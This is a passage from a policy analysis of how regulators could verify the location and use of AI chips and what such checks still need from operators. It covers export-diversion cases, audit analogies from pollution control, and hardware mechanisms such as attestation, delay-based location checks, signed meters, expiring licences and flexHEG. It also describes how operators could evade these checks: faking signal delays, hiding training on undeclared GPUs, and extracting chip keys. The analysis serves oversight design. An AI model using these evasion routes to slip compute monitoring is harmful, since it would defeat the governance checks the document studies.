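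Nvidia's figures have not matched outside records. Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners, but Bloomberg found that the count was 50,000 too low, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia had also told Washington that it had visited eight data-centre operators, two of which said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

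Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after the ban. The New York Times reported on 1 December 2026 that more than $800 million of Nvidia hardware had reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary between October 2025 and February 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm*. Both figures include November 2025, so they may count some of the same shipments. Nvidia says the Commerce Department let it send parts and replacement components after the ban. But 17,544 chips would fill about 244 racks, which is a lot for replacements. Other companies may have shipped them without Nvidia's involvement.

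None of this establishes whether Nvidia's count was a lie, a careless mistake or the best it could do. Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors and server makers, so it may not have known who finally received them. It also had a financial reason not to look too hard, because it was earning billions from the sales. The press has mostly tested Nvidia's statements about Megaspeed's chips, and it is not publicly known whether Megaspeed itself gave a false inventory to any government.

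A Chinese bank's paperwork provided the most specific evidence. In November 2026 Bloomberg reviewed filings for a 96 million yuan loan, which showed that a company called Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged as collateral a GB300 rack at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. Bloomberg entered the rack's serial number from the filings into a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had made the rack, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*.

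Gigabyte at first declined to say who had bought the rack. Three days after the story appeared, it announced that it had traced the serial numbers to shipments it made in late 2025 to a Malaysian customer, which it did not name, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Gigabyte requires customers to promise in writing not to divert its products, but if the filings are accurate, the rack reached Shanghai anyway. Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* reports that Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted chips to the site. Malaysia's trade ministry says it never gave Megaspeed's subsidiary a permit to re-export chips and is checking with customs whether any left the country, according to the Romanian outlet Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client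 Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*.

The loan filing was useful because Shanghai Shuoyao made it for a lender, who wanted to know exactly what it could seize if the borrower didn't pay. Any customer can easily sign a promise not to divert chips. Inspectors should generally give more weight to documents written for someone who would lose money if they were wrong, such as loan filings, insurance schedules and invoices. Some of these exist for American hyperscalers too, although a company that buys its chips with its own cash has no loan filing for them.

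### Gas turbines in Memphis

In Memphis, Tennessee, an environmental group used aerial thermal images to check an official statement about how many gas turbines were running at xAI's Colossus data centre. xAI had installed the turbines to help power the site, and in January 2025 it applied to the county health department for a permit covering 15 of them. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the turbines because of their pollution, commissioned aerial photographs that showed 35, with a combined capacity of about 420 megawatts. The city's mayor, Paul Young, said that only 15 were running. The group then released the thermal images, which showed at least 33 giving off heat.

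Mayor Young's statement was evidently wrong, but that doesn't prove that xAI lied. Young was not the operator, and it isn't clear where he got his figure. He may have confused the number of turbines in the application with the number in use. The photographs couldn't settle the legal question either, because the county held that temporary turbines needed no permit in their first year. In July 2025, the county issued a permit for 15 turbines.

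The check required neither xAI's cooperation nor access to the site. The group had an interest in the result, but anyone else could have flown over and repeated the measurement. An inspector could therefore test an operator's statement about its power supply fairly easily from outside.

### Who had access to the Pentagon's systems

The people who maintain a computer also count as its users, because they may be able to read or change what is on it. In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. Rules barred foreigners from handling the department's sensitive data, so American "digital escorts" with security clearances entered the engineers' commands for them. Current and former staff and contractors said that many escorts lacked the technical knowledge to tell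 whether a command was harmful. ProPublica reported a risk of espionage but did not claim that the engineers had stolen anything.

Microsoft said it had disclosed the escort system to the government. In August ProPublica published details of the security plan Microsoft had submitted to the Pentagon that year. The plan described escorted access for staff who had not passed the required screening, but did not mention that any of them were foreign engineers or were in China. Microsoft had stopped using China-based engineers for this work within days of the first article, and the Pentagon later sent it a formal letter of concern.

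Microsoft clearly knew where its engineers were, so it can't say it didn't know. Whether the plan was deceptive or merely vague depends partly on what the Pentagon had asked. Officials who read "escorted access" could have asked where the people under escort were located, but apparently none did. A form for AI chips should require a list of every country from which staff can administer the machines. A vague answer would then make the filing incomplete, and a false one would be easier to punish.

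An outside assessor had also checked the plan. Under the federal approval scheme for cloud services, independent assessors examine a company's security, but the company hires and pays them. An assessor in that position can still do honest work, but it has less reason to pursue an awkward question that the government hasn't raised.

Opaque ownership creates a similar difficulty on the customer's side, because an operator may correctly record which company signed the contract and still not know who owns that company. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, gives Megaspeed as an example of an opaque corporate structure.

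### When the operator does not know

Microsoft's dealings with an Israeli military unit are closer to a case in which the operator really didn't know what its customer was doing. In May 2025, after months of employee protests, Microsoft announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that its cloud and AI services had been used to harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

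In August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence agency, had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud in Europe. Microsoft ordered a second review, with the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled the services mentioned earlier.

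The reviewers used Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages. They did not read the customer's data, which the company's privacy commitments protect. The records could show how much storage the ministry used and where, but not what it kept there. Journalists with sources inside the companies and the military supplied that information.

The excuse has limits, because the Guardian also reported that Microsoft engineers had worked closely with the unit. Some employees may have known or suspected more than head office did, and if head office didn't know because it never asked the right people, that is a kind of negligence. But even a diligent operator that respected its customers' privacy could have accurately reported storage and computing use and still missed the surveillance. Similarly, an operator of AI chips could report exactly how many hours a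 customer used without reliably knowing what model the customer had trained.

### Two analogies from pollution control

Environmental regulators have dealt for decades with companies that report on themselves, and economists have measured how truthful those reports are. Two studies make useful analogies for data centres.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised trial with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain factories there had to have environmental audits, but each chose and paid its own auditor. The trial kept this system for 240 factories and introduced a new one for another 233. The new system assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated the measurements at some factories,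 and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, while the repeat measurements put the share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings sat just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it wasn't. Firms that audited factories under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the difference did not come only from choosing better auditors. The factories cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters improved.

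The lesson about who chooses and pays the auditor plausibly carries over to the assessors whom cloud companies hire and to Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed, where the inspector was also the seller, because the conflict of interest isn't specific to pollution. However, the Gujarat trial introduced several changes together, so a regulator can't tell from it which ones to copy. Random assignment of auditors, for example, might achieve much less without repeat measurements.

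Data centres also differ from factories in ways that weaken the remedy. A technician can return to a factory a few weeks later and expect similar smoke, but no one can measure a training run after it ends, so the second inspector would need a record that someone else made at the time. Gujarat also had enough trained auditors to assign them at random, while few people outside Google could audit a TPU cluster. And the suspicious cluster of readings just below the limit was visible because there were hundreds of factories. Looking for neoclouds that report slightly less than 12,000,000 TPP could help a regulator, but five hyperscalers are too few to produce such a clear pattern.

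The second study tested automatic meters. In *Quantifying Coal Power Plant Responses to Tighter SO2 Emissions Standards in China*, Valerie Karplus, Shuang Zhang and Douglas Almond (2018) compared readings from monitors in power plants' chimneys with measurements by a NASA satellite. The plants ran the monitors themselves and sent the data to the government. From July 2014, existing plants had to meet a tighter sulphur dioxide limit of 50 milligrams per cubic metre in heavily polluted "key regions" and 200 in most other places.

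The plants' monitors showed concentrations falling by an average of 13.9% after the deadline. The satellite data broadly matched this where the limit was looser. In the key regions, where the limit was toughest, plants reported larger falls, but the satellite data did not show a matching improvement. The researchers suspected that some plants there had falsified or left out readings. They could not prove this for a particular plant, because a satellite measures all the sulphur dioxide over an area, whatever its source.

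A chip-usage meter that the operator maintains would be in much the same position as those monitors. The Chinese results also suggest that a regulator should not assume reports that are accurate under an easy rule will stay accurate under a strict one. An operator with no reason to misstate its chip-hours today might have one once a limit starts to delay its next model.

There is no good equivalent of the satellite for monitoring AI chips. The law limits sulphur dioxide itself, and anyone with the right instrument can measure it once it leaves the chimney. A data centre's heat shows roughly how hard its machines are working, as the turbines did in Memphis, but it doesn't show what the chips computed. An independent measurement of that has to come from inside the building.

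## Choosing on-chip checks by what they still need from the operator

A chip that measures its own work still has to send the result off-site, normally over the operator's network. It may also depend on software that the operator installs, on staff who don't tamper with the hardware, and on an honest list of the chips at each site. These needs vary widely among the five mechanisms that researchers discuss most: remote attestation, location checks by signal delay, meters that sign their logs, operating licences that expire, and the flexHEG device.

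All five rely on digital signatures, so a dishonest operator can withhold a message it carries but can't change it without invalidating the signature. A verifier that expects signed messages on a fixed schedule therefore mainly has to worry about messages that don't arrive and chips it doesn't know about.

### Remote attestation

In remote attestation, the verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with a fingerprint of its software. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 mechanisms, Ansari (2026) explains that the manufacturer fuses keys into Nvidia's H100 chip. A program on the host server, the ordinary computer that houses the GPU, passes the signed evidence to Nvidia's attestation service. According to Intel, the service compares the evidence with "golden measurements", the reference values for approved firmware. A pass confirms the chip and its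 firmware but does not show what job the chip is running.

This would help in cases like the one described in a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, which Avellar and Grunewald (2026) recount in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Prosecutors allege that the men sent servers to China and, to fool inspectors, replaced them with non-working replicas bearing the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. A non-working replica can't sign a random number, even if it carries a copied sticker. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that inspectors screen by serial number first, then confirm with signed answers from working chips.

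The replicas made a site look as if it had more chips than it did. An operator hiding a training run instead wants to use chips that the verifier doesn't count. To catch that, the verifier needs a list of chips from a source other than the operator, such as the manufacturer's delivery records.

Attestation is the most mature of the five mechanisms. Nvidia sells it as part of confidential computing, which hides a customer's data from whoever runs the machine. It is therefore already designed to protect against an untrustworthy operator, at least one that attacks through software. Its main limit is scale. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that these protections did not yet cover a job that runs on several GPUs. Nvidia has announced them for whole racks of 72 Vera Rubin chips, but a training run on 40,000 chips would fill more than 550 racks.

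### Location from signal delay

A location check adds a stopwatch to attestation. A "landmark" server at a known place sends a random number to the chip, the chip signs it, and the landmark measures how long the answer takes. The signature matters because otherwise any computer near the landmark could reply in the chip's place. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

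maximum distance = signal speed × (round-trip time − chip's processing time) ÷ 2

*AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* gives the speed of light as 300 kilometres per millisecond and the speed of a signal in optical fibre as about 200. The table shows the formula's results for four delays, with processing time already subtracted.

| Delay | Radius at fibre speed | Radius at the speed of light |
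|---|---|---|
| 0.32 milliseconds | 32 km (20 miles) | 48 km |
| 0.8 milliseconds | 80 km (50 miles) | 120 km |
| 5 milliseconds | 500 km | 750 km |
| 20 milliseconds | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

Suppose an operator says its chips are in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a landmark in nearby Singapore gets an answer from them after 5 milliseconds. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 20 milliseconds by fibre, or 13 at the speed of light. The verifier can therefore rule out China, but it can't tell Johor from Kuala Lumpur or the Indonesian island of Batam, which are both within 500 km of the landmark.

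Accuracy therefore depends on a nearby landmark and a direct connection. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a Tech Times report that attributes an estimate of about 20 miles at best to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Center for AI Safety, which supports location checks, puts the accuracy at about 50 miles. Even a circle with a 20-mile radius covers about 3,200 square kilometres, more than four times the area of Singapore. That is accurate enough to catch most smuggling across borders, but not to show which of several neighbouring data centres holds the chip.

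Most errors make an honest chip look too far away, because cables bend and routers add delay. But a chip can also look too close. If the verifier allows 10 milliseconds for signing and an attacker's chip signs in 4, the chip can be 600 km further away than it appears. The verifier can also underestimate the distance if it assumes ordinary internet routes and the operator uses a faster private cable. Avellar and Grunewald describe this evasion and another, taking over a landmark server. Using several landmarks makes both harder, since the chip has to lie where all their circles overlap.

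The check is cheap for a large chip maker, even at the higher of two estimates. Avellar and Grunewald estimate under $1 million for firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Ansari estimates less than $1 million over several years for everything. Both take their figures from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's report *Location Verification for AI Chips*, so the true cost is uncertain.

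A chip can respond only if it is running and connected, so the check would have given no readings for the Blackwell chips that Nvidia said it had found in Megaspeed's warehouses. Avellar and Grunewald's proposed procedure also relies on the exporter or end user to start the exchange when BIS asks, so a request may go unanswered because the operator never ran the program.

Location evidence adds almost nothing to oversight of a hyperscaler that trains its own model in Texas. The chips are where the company said they were, and the signal delay used to locate them is the same whatever they are computing.

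### What Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence collects

Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia now requires non-US neoclouds to deploy, combines attestation with ordinary monitoring. Nvidia (2026) describes an "agent", a small program that runs on the operator's host servers and sends data to Nvidia's cloud. The operator's own staff download the agent, install it and enrol each machine with a token. They run it with administrator rights, as the commands in Nvidia's *Usage* show.

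The agent records each GPU's power draw, temperature, clock speed, memory use, error codes and utilisation (how busy it is). It also collects data about the host's processor, disks, network and drivers. Nvidia says the agent only reads data and can't change the host's settings. It runs an attestation check once a day or on request, but only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Owners of older Hopper chips, such as the H100, get only the monitoring.

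Nvidia says the chip signs the integrity measurements, but mentions no signature on the power and utilisation readings, which reach Nvidia through a program on a machine that the operator controls. Nvidia has published this program's source code so that customers can see what it collects. A skilled operator could apparently modify the code to send invented readings, but couldn't forge the signed measurements without the chip's key.

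Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software handles location in two ways, and only the second could contradict a false label from the operator. First, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, the operator's staff assign machines to a "compute zone", such as a data centre or a country. Second, an Nvidia official said the software would estimate location from communication delays to Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

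Coverage is still small. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that the system covers more than 100,000 GPUs, while customs data show about 136,000 Nvidia chips going to Megaspeed alone. Nvidia has not disclosed a penalty for neoclouds that fail to comply, and its announcement gave no start date.

If an operator stopped the agent, Nvidia would see the machine disappear from its dashboard and could check the serial number against its sales records. While the agent reports accurately, its readings might show that 5,000 chips had been close to full load for six weeks, but not who had used them or what model resulted.

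### Meters that sign their logs

A compute meter counts the operations a chip performs. At regular intervals, the verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip uses a key that never leaves it to sign that number along with its serial number, the time and its running total of operations. The verifier subtracts the previous total from the new one, and can then add up the results for all the chips at a site, or at several sites that an operator has linked to train one model.

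If an operator blocks the chip's messages for a month and then lets them through, the next running total still includes everything the chip did during that month. The operator can hide that work permanently only by blocking all later messages or tampering with the chip.

An on-chip meter is the most direct check on an operator's own training, because it works without a customer, an invoice or a contract. A verifier with daily readings could follow the total as it approached 10^26 operations. But the same chips could also perform that many operations while answering users' requests, and the total alone doesn't show how much of the work was training. The verifier would still have to rely on the operator to report that.

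Researchers have two ideas for reducing this dependence on the operator. One is to classify the work from signs such as power use and network traffic. Ansari reports classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested them against an operator that disguises its work. Yonadav Shavit proposed the other idea, which is for the chip's firmware to save a fingerprint of the model's weights from time to time. The developer would later have to show inspectors a training run that produces the same fingerprints. Efficient ways to check these records still need research.

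H100 chips already contain counters for operations, memory access and traffic between chips. Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a meter, because engineers designed them for finding faults and anyone with access to the firmware can reach them. A meter that could resist tampering by the operator needs new hardware, and no working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that it would take four more years for enough chips to have it.

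### Operating licences that expire

With a licence, the chip checks a message instead of sending evidence. It generates a random number, which the operator forwards to a licensing authority. The authority signs a licence containing that number and an allowance, such as 30 days or a set amount of computation. The chip checks the signature with the authority's public key, which is hardwired into the chip, and then counts down the allowance. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old licence.

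The authority's private key never enters the data centre, so the operator can't issue itself a licence even if it takes a chip apart. It might still try to disable the part of the chip that checks for a licence. James Petrie's design, which Ansari describes, makes this harder by spreading thousands of small security blocks over the chip, each controlling some circuits that the chip needs to work. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. When the licensed allowance runs out, the blocks halt those circuits and the chip stops working properly. In a scheme from the research organisation RAND, a chip without a licence slows to 1% of its normal performance.

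A licence alone shows the authority little more than which chips have sent renewal requests. It is useful because the authority can refuse to renew it. Petrie and Aarne suggest renewing a licence only after auditors have received evidence that the operator followed the rules, which would give the operator a strong reason to keep its meters reporting.

The length of the allowance decides how much an operator can do after it breaks with the authority. With 40,000 chips and a fresh 30-day licence, it could still perform

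40,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 4.1 × 10^25 operations

That is four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but less than half of California's threshold. A seven-day licence would allow about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU threshold. An operator that had already trained on these chips for 60 days would need about 12 more days to reach 10^26 operations, so the authority also has to know how much computation the chips had done before the break.

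No chip maker has built such licensing for governance. Intel sells something similar through its On Demand programme, which lets customers pay to unlock features of a processor they already have. Ansari judges that hardware-enforced licences still need research and development. The firmware version that Petrie and Aarne describe might come sooner, because it could run on existing chips.

### A separate processor that checks the accelerator

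A flexHEG consists of a "guarantee processor" and a secure enclosure around both it and the accelerator. In the strongest version, the guarantee processor sits where data enters and leaves the accelerator, for example in place of the network controller, which connects the chip to others. It checks the instructions and data passing through against the agreed rules and can block work that breaks them. Baker and colleagues class this as an off-chip check because a separate device does the monitoring.

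Suppose the rule is that no training run may exceed 10^26 operations without approval. The guarantee processors encrypt the traffic between accelerators, so the operator can't join chips into a cluster without them. Each processor tracks the work of its own accelerator, and together they compute the run's total operations without counting any twice. They then use a key protected by the enclosure to sign a statement that the run stayed below the limit. The verifier learns whether the operator followed the rule, but doesn't see the code, the data or the model.

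The operator still provides electricity, cooling and a connection to carry the signed statement. It has to be honest about accelerators that have no guarantee processor, but not about what an accelerator with one is doing, which is the main advance over a simple meter. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) says that a device with a guarantee processor could also measure its own distance from a landmark and sign only the statement that it is in a permitted area, without revealing where.

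Nobody has built a complete flexHEG. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power from outside the accelerator, a much simpler task. Their design goals included large-scale deployment by 2027, but Ansari found in April 2026 that the design still needed research and development.

### Comparing dependence on the operator

The table assumes that the keys are secure and that the verifier has a list of the chips. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might extract a chip's key.

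| Mechanism | What it still needs from the operator | Failures it addresses | What the verifier sees if the operator stops cooperating | Does silence count as a violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | Network, host software and physical care; honesty about use | False reports about which chips are real and what firmware they run | No answer, only the date of the last pass | Only if a rule sets a schedule |
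| Location by delay | Network, host software and physical care; honesty about use | False reports about where chips are | No answer, as from a chip in a crate | Only for chips that the operator has declared as installed |
| Signed meter | Network and physical care; honesty about the purpose of the work | Own training; false totals; compulsion, if the verifier is outside the state's reach | The last total, then a gap | If a rule sets a schedule; a later total also reveals the work done in the gap |
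| Expiring licence | Physical care, and a way to deliver renewals | Own training and compulsion, by limiting further work; not false reports | No request for renewal | No rule needed, because the chip stops or slows down |
| flexHEG | Network, and some physical care despite the enclosure | All three, on accelerators that have the device | No signed statement; the device can also block the accelerator | If the rules say so; the device can also enforce them itself |

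Location checks and attestation work best against an operator that lies about its hardware, which is the main concern of export control. To oversee an operator's own training, a regulator would want a signed meter or a flexHEG. Protection against compulsion depends on who controls the verifier and the keys, so no mechanism in the table provides it by technical means alone.

Whether silence counts as a violation is mostly a legal choice, and a good rule has to allow for chips that break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of the chips each year. At that rate, an operator with 40,000 chips would replace about 180 a year, or three or four a week. A regulator could accept that many silent chips with a short explanation. If 758 H100s, enough to cross the TPP threshold, went silent in the same week, the regulator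 would have good reason to send an inspector.

The regulator could also ask to see some of the silent chips. Avellar and Grunewald describe a proposal in which BIS would choose serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to an American embassy, consulate or trade office. To limit disruption, BIS could lend the owner replacements from a reserve stock. The inspection would show whether an operator still has a chip, but not what the chip had computed.

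### Objections to building controls into chips

Nvidia's David Reber has warned about hackers, and his warning applies most strongly to controls that can switch off thousands of chips. Critics also compare location checks to the Clipper Chip, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. The US government promoted this encryption chip in the 1990s, with a built-in way for officials to read the messages. The Center for AI Safety replies that location software would be transparent, under the owner's control, and no more of a backdoor than the fleet management tools owners already use. It also points out that the Chip Security Act does not require features that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing means disabling a chip outside a permitted area.

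That reply is convincing for attestation, location checks and meters. An attacker who broke into such a system might steal or falsify information, but could not turn off the chips. The reply doesn't work for licences, because an attacker could take the licensing authority offline and wait for every chip's allowance to run out. Longer allowances would give the authority more time to recover, but also give a dishonest operator more time to finish a training run. Requiring several parties to sign each licence protects against a stolen key or an abusive government, but adds more ways for a renewal to fail.

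Companies also worry about their secrets. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, lists privacy for chip owners among the open challenges. A rival could use meter readings to work out how large a company's next model will be. Utilisation data sent to Nvidia are sensitive for the same reason, since some of its largest customers design competing chips. The regulator could receive the readings directly, or learn only that a run had crossed a threshold. A flexHEG would reveal still less. But a verifier that sees less is less likely to notice something the rules didn't anticipate, and Ansari concludes that perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible.

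The slowdown depends on how closely the mechanism monitors the chip. Signing a few measurements a day should barely affect performance. A flexHEG in the data path has to keep up with all the traffic to and from the accelerator, and Ansari notes that nobody has published a figure for how much this slows the chip. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations require it, and 20% if governments or company leaders strongly support it.

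### Lead times and chips already in use

Ansari rates each mechanism as deployable now, "near-term" (needing engineering but no basic research), needing research and development, or speculative. The table shows these ratings alongside other estimates.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating, April 2026 | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | Near-term with existing commercial features; needs research to withstand hostile states | Nvidia already offers it on its newest chips |
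| Location by delay | Near-term in software; needs research for tamper-resistant hardware | Scher and Thiergart: high feasibility, two to four years; Avellar and Grunewald: about one year, high effectiveness |
| Signed meter | Needs research and development | Aarne and colleagues: 18 months to four years, then four more to spread |
| Expiring licence | Needs research and development; remote disablement is politically speculative | Petrie and Aarne: a firmware version may be possible sooner |
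| flexHEG | Needs research and development | Petrie and Aarne: 3.7 to 7.9 years if built into new chips |

Avellar and Grunewald's "high effectiveness" rating for location checks applies to catching smuggled chips, not to exposing a hyperscaler's training run, which those checks aren't designed to do. Ansari finds a similar mismatch for treaties, where the mechanisms a verifier needs most are the least mature.

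Petrie and Aarne's range for flexHEG is the sum of two periods. Chip makers might need one to four years to put the device into all leading designs, and older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become too weak for frontier work. If manufacturers began at the start of 2027, the transition would finish between late 2030 and late 2034. Until then, an operator could train on older accelerators without the device. A regulator that waits until it needs the evidence will therefore go without it for several years, which is a reason to begin development before deciding on the rules.

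Some checks are possible on chips already in data centres. An engineering team has demonstrated a basic location check on the H100, and TRT World reports that Nvidia was exploring support for its Hopper and older Ampere generations. A signed firmware update could add more functions, but they can be no more secure than the hardware they run on. Baker and colleagues warn that insecure chips may need to be replaced before a verifier can rely on their built-in features.

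A regulator could also add hardware to the old chips. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the network controller or using a spare slot in the server, which might need less help from the accelerator's designer. Baker and colleagues suggest external devices, including power sensors and network taps, which copy the data passing between chips. An independent team would compare the records from these devices with the work the operator declared, perhaps repeating small parts of it on a computer that both sides trust. The operator would have to let someone install and maintain the equipment inside its data centre.

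## Judging independence when the operator owns or designed the chip

An on-chip check constrains the operator only if the operator can't get a valid signature on a false statement. Every operator physically possesses its chips, which might let it extract a key or alter the hardware. An operator with in-house chips may also control the design and the keys, so it might be able to sign a false statement without attacking the chip. An Nvidia GPU in an Amazon data centre therefore raises only the problem of possession, while a TPU in a Google data centre also raises the problem of control over the design and keys.

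### What confidential computing promises

Confidential computing is the closest commercial product to what a verifier needs, because vendors sell it to customers who don't want to trust the operator. A hospital that rents GPUs, for example, may worry that a cloud administrator could read patient records while the GPUs process them. With confidential computing, the hospital's work runs in a protected virtual machine (software that behaves like a separate computer), and the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the operator's software can't read. The hospital uses remote attestation to check the machine before sending any records.

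Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises this protection for AI models "even in shared or cloud environments". *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the goal as preventing the host machine from reading or altering the customer's code and data.

The operator can still cut the machine's power or network connection, and Nertney and Mandakolathur say the product does not protect against such denial of service. According to Nvidia, the operator's software also switches confidential mode on and off for each H100. A hospital that had paid for the mode could refuse to send its records unless it was on. When an operator trains its own model, no customer insists on the mode, so a regulator would have to require it.

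Requiring confidential mode could make metering harder. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the full mode disables the GPU's performance counters, because an attacker could use them to infer what the chip is doing. A simple meter might rely on those counters. A regulator that wanted both privacy and metering on current chips would need either a design change from Nvidia or another way to measure the work.

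Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points out a further gap. Attestation vouches for one virtual machine, but the operator can start another that runs different software. A verifier could receive perfect evidence about the declared work and none about the rest. Gloria Z imagines a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations a second, that hides 1% of its computing power:

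10,000 × 10^15 × 0.01 = 10^17 operations per second

10^24 ÷ 10^17 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

The total of 10^24 operations is a threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Gloria Z was a fellow. In the modes that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe, each GPU belongs to only one virtual machine at a time, so the operator would have to hide the work on undeclared GPUs or run it when the declared work was stopped. A verifier that accounted for every chip-hour could look for both.

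### Physical possession

Nertney and Mandakolathur's threat model includes "basic physical attacks" but excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". Nvidia's protection also depends on an Intel or AMD processor in the same server, because the GPU works as an extension of the processor's protected virtual machine. A verifier therefore has to consider which attacks those companies exclude too.

Research published in 2025 found that someone with physical possession of a server can break its attestation. Intel replied that such attacks fall outside the protection it offers, as it had stated in 2021, and that it would not list them in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It recommended an optional mode on newer processors that adds protection against some of the attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), published that October, acknowledged that researchers had extended another attack to newer processors,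 but did not change the company's position.

AMD (2025) also said that physical attacks were out of scope and that it planned no fix. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a separate flaw that requires physical access and calls it outside the threat model too, but AMD released firmware updates for it from 2 December 2025 as an extra layer of defence. Vendors may therefore fix problems they never promised to prevent, but a verifier can't rely on them to do so.

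The exclusions make commercial sense. The hospital mainly fears a dishonest administrator or another customer, and Gloria Z notes that locked cages and security cameras normally deter staff from tampering with the hardware. But if the operator itself is under suspicion, the suspect controls the guards and cameras. Intel advises those who rely on attestation to find out how well a machine is physically protected, and says that platform owners can prove which machines they control. Proof that a server is in Microsoft's building would reassure a hospital, but not a regulator investigating Microsoft.

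Having one server doesn't automatically let an operator falsify the records of a large training run. Nvidia puts a different private key in each H100, so a key extracted from one chip should let the operator falsify only that chip's records. To falsify the records of 40,000 chips, the operator would have to repeat the extraction many times, which would involve more staff and probably leave more traces. This protection works only if the verifier knows the identity of every chip and rejects any identity that appears twice.

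### Severe and unsolved security problems

Baker and colleagues, whose working paper has not been peer reviewed, describe the hardware-security problems of on-chip verification as "severe, unsolved". They base this partly on the industry's record. Individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated security features made by leading companies, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. But some protections have improved. Breaking the iPhone's protected start-up was common in the early 2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones whose software is years out of date.

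Baker and colleagues blame some of the problems on how companies develop chips. Academics they interviewed said that hardware companies rarely invite leading outside laboratories to attack their products. AI chips also generally lack a separate region used only for security. Such a region would be easier to protect because it would do less. But security features can slow a chip down or delay its release, and customers pay mostly for performance.

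Even if companies improved their practices, a verifier might still distrust the chip's designer or manufacturer, and the party under inspection would still control the building where the chip runs. Engineers can't repair many hardware flaws after a chip is made. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

They don't rule out that existing protections are good enough. That seems more plausible for domestic regulation, where an operator caught tampering could face prosecution and lose access to new chips, than for a treaty between rival states. But even an unbreakable root of trust gives little assurance about an operator that can issue its own keys.

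### Five control points

A verifier that receives a signed statement depends on whoever specified the chip's root of trust, issued its keys, signed its firmware, compiled the list of genuine chips and runs the server that checks the signatures. The table shows what a dishonest party could do with each of these powers. The entries for Google are partly inferred, as explained below.

| Control point | What its holder could do | Nvidia GPU at Amazon | TPU at Google |
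|---|---|---|---|
| Specifying the root of trust | Leave a weakness known only to the designer | Nvidia | Google |
| Issuing keys | Give a valid identity to a chip that doesn't exist | Nvidia | Google |
| Signing firmware | Approve a version that undercounts the chip's work | Nvidia | Probably Google |
| Keeping the list of genuine chips | Leave chips off, so that nobody expects to hear from them | Nvidia | Google |
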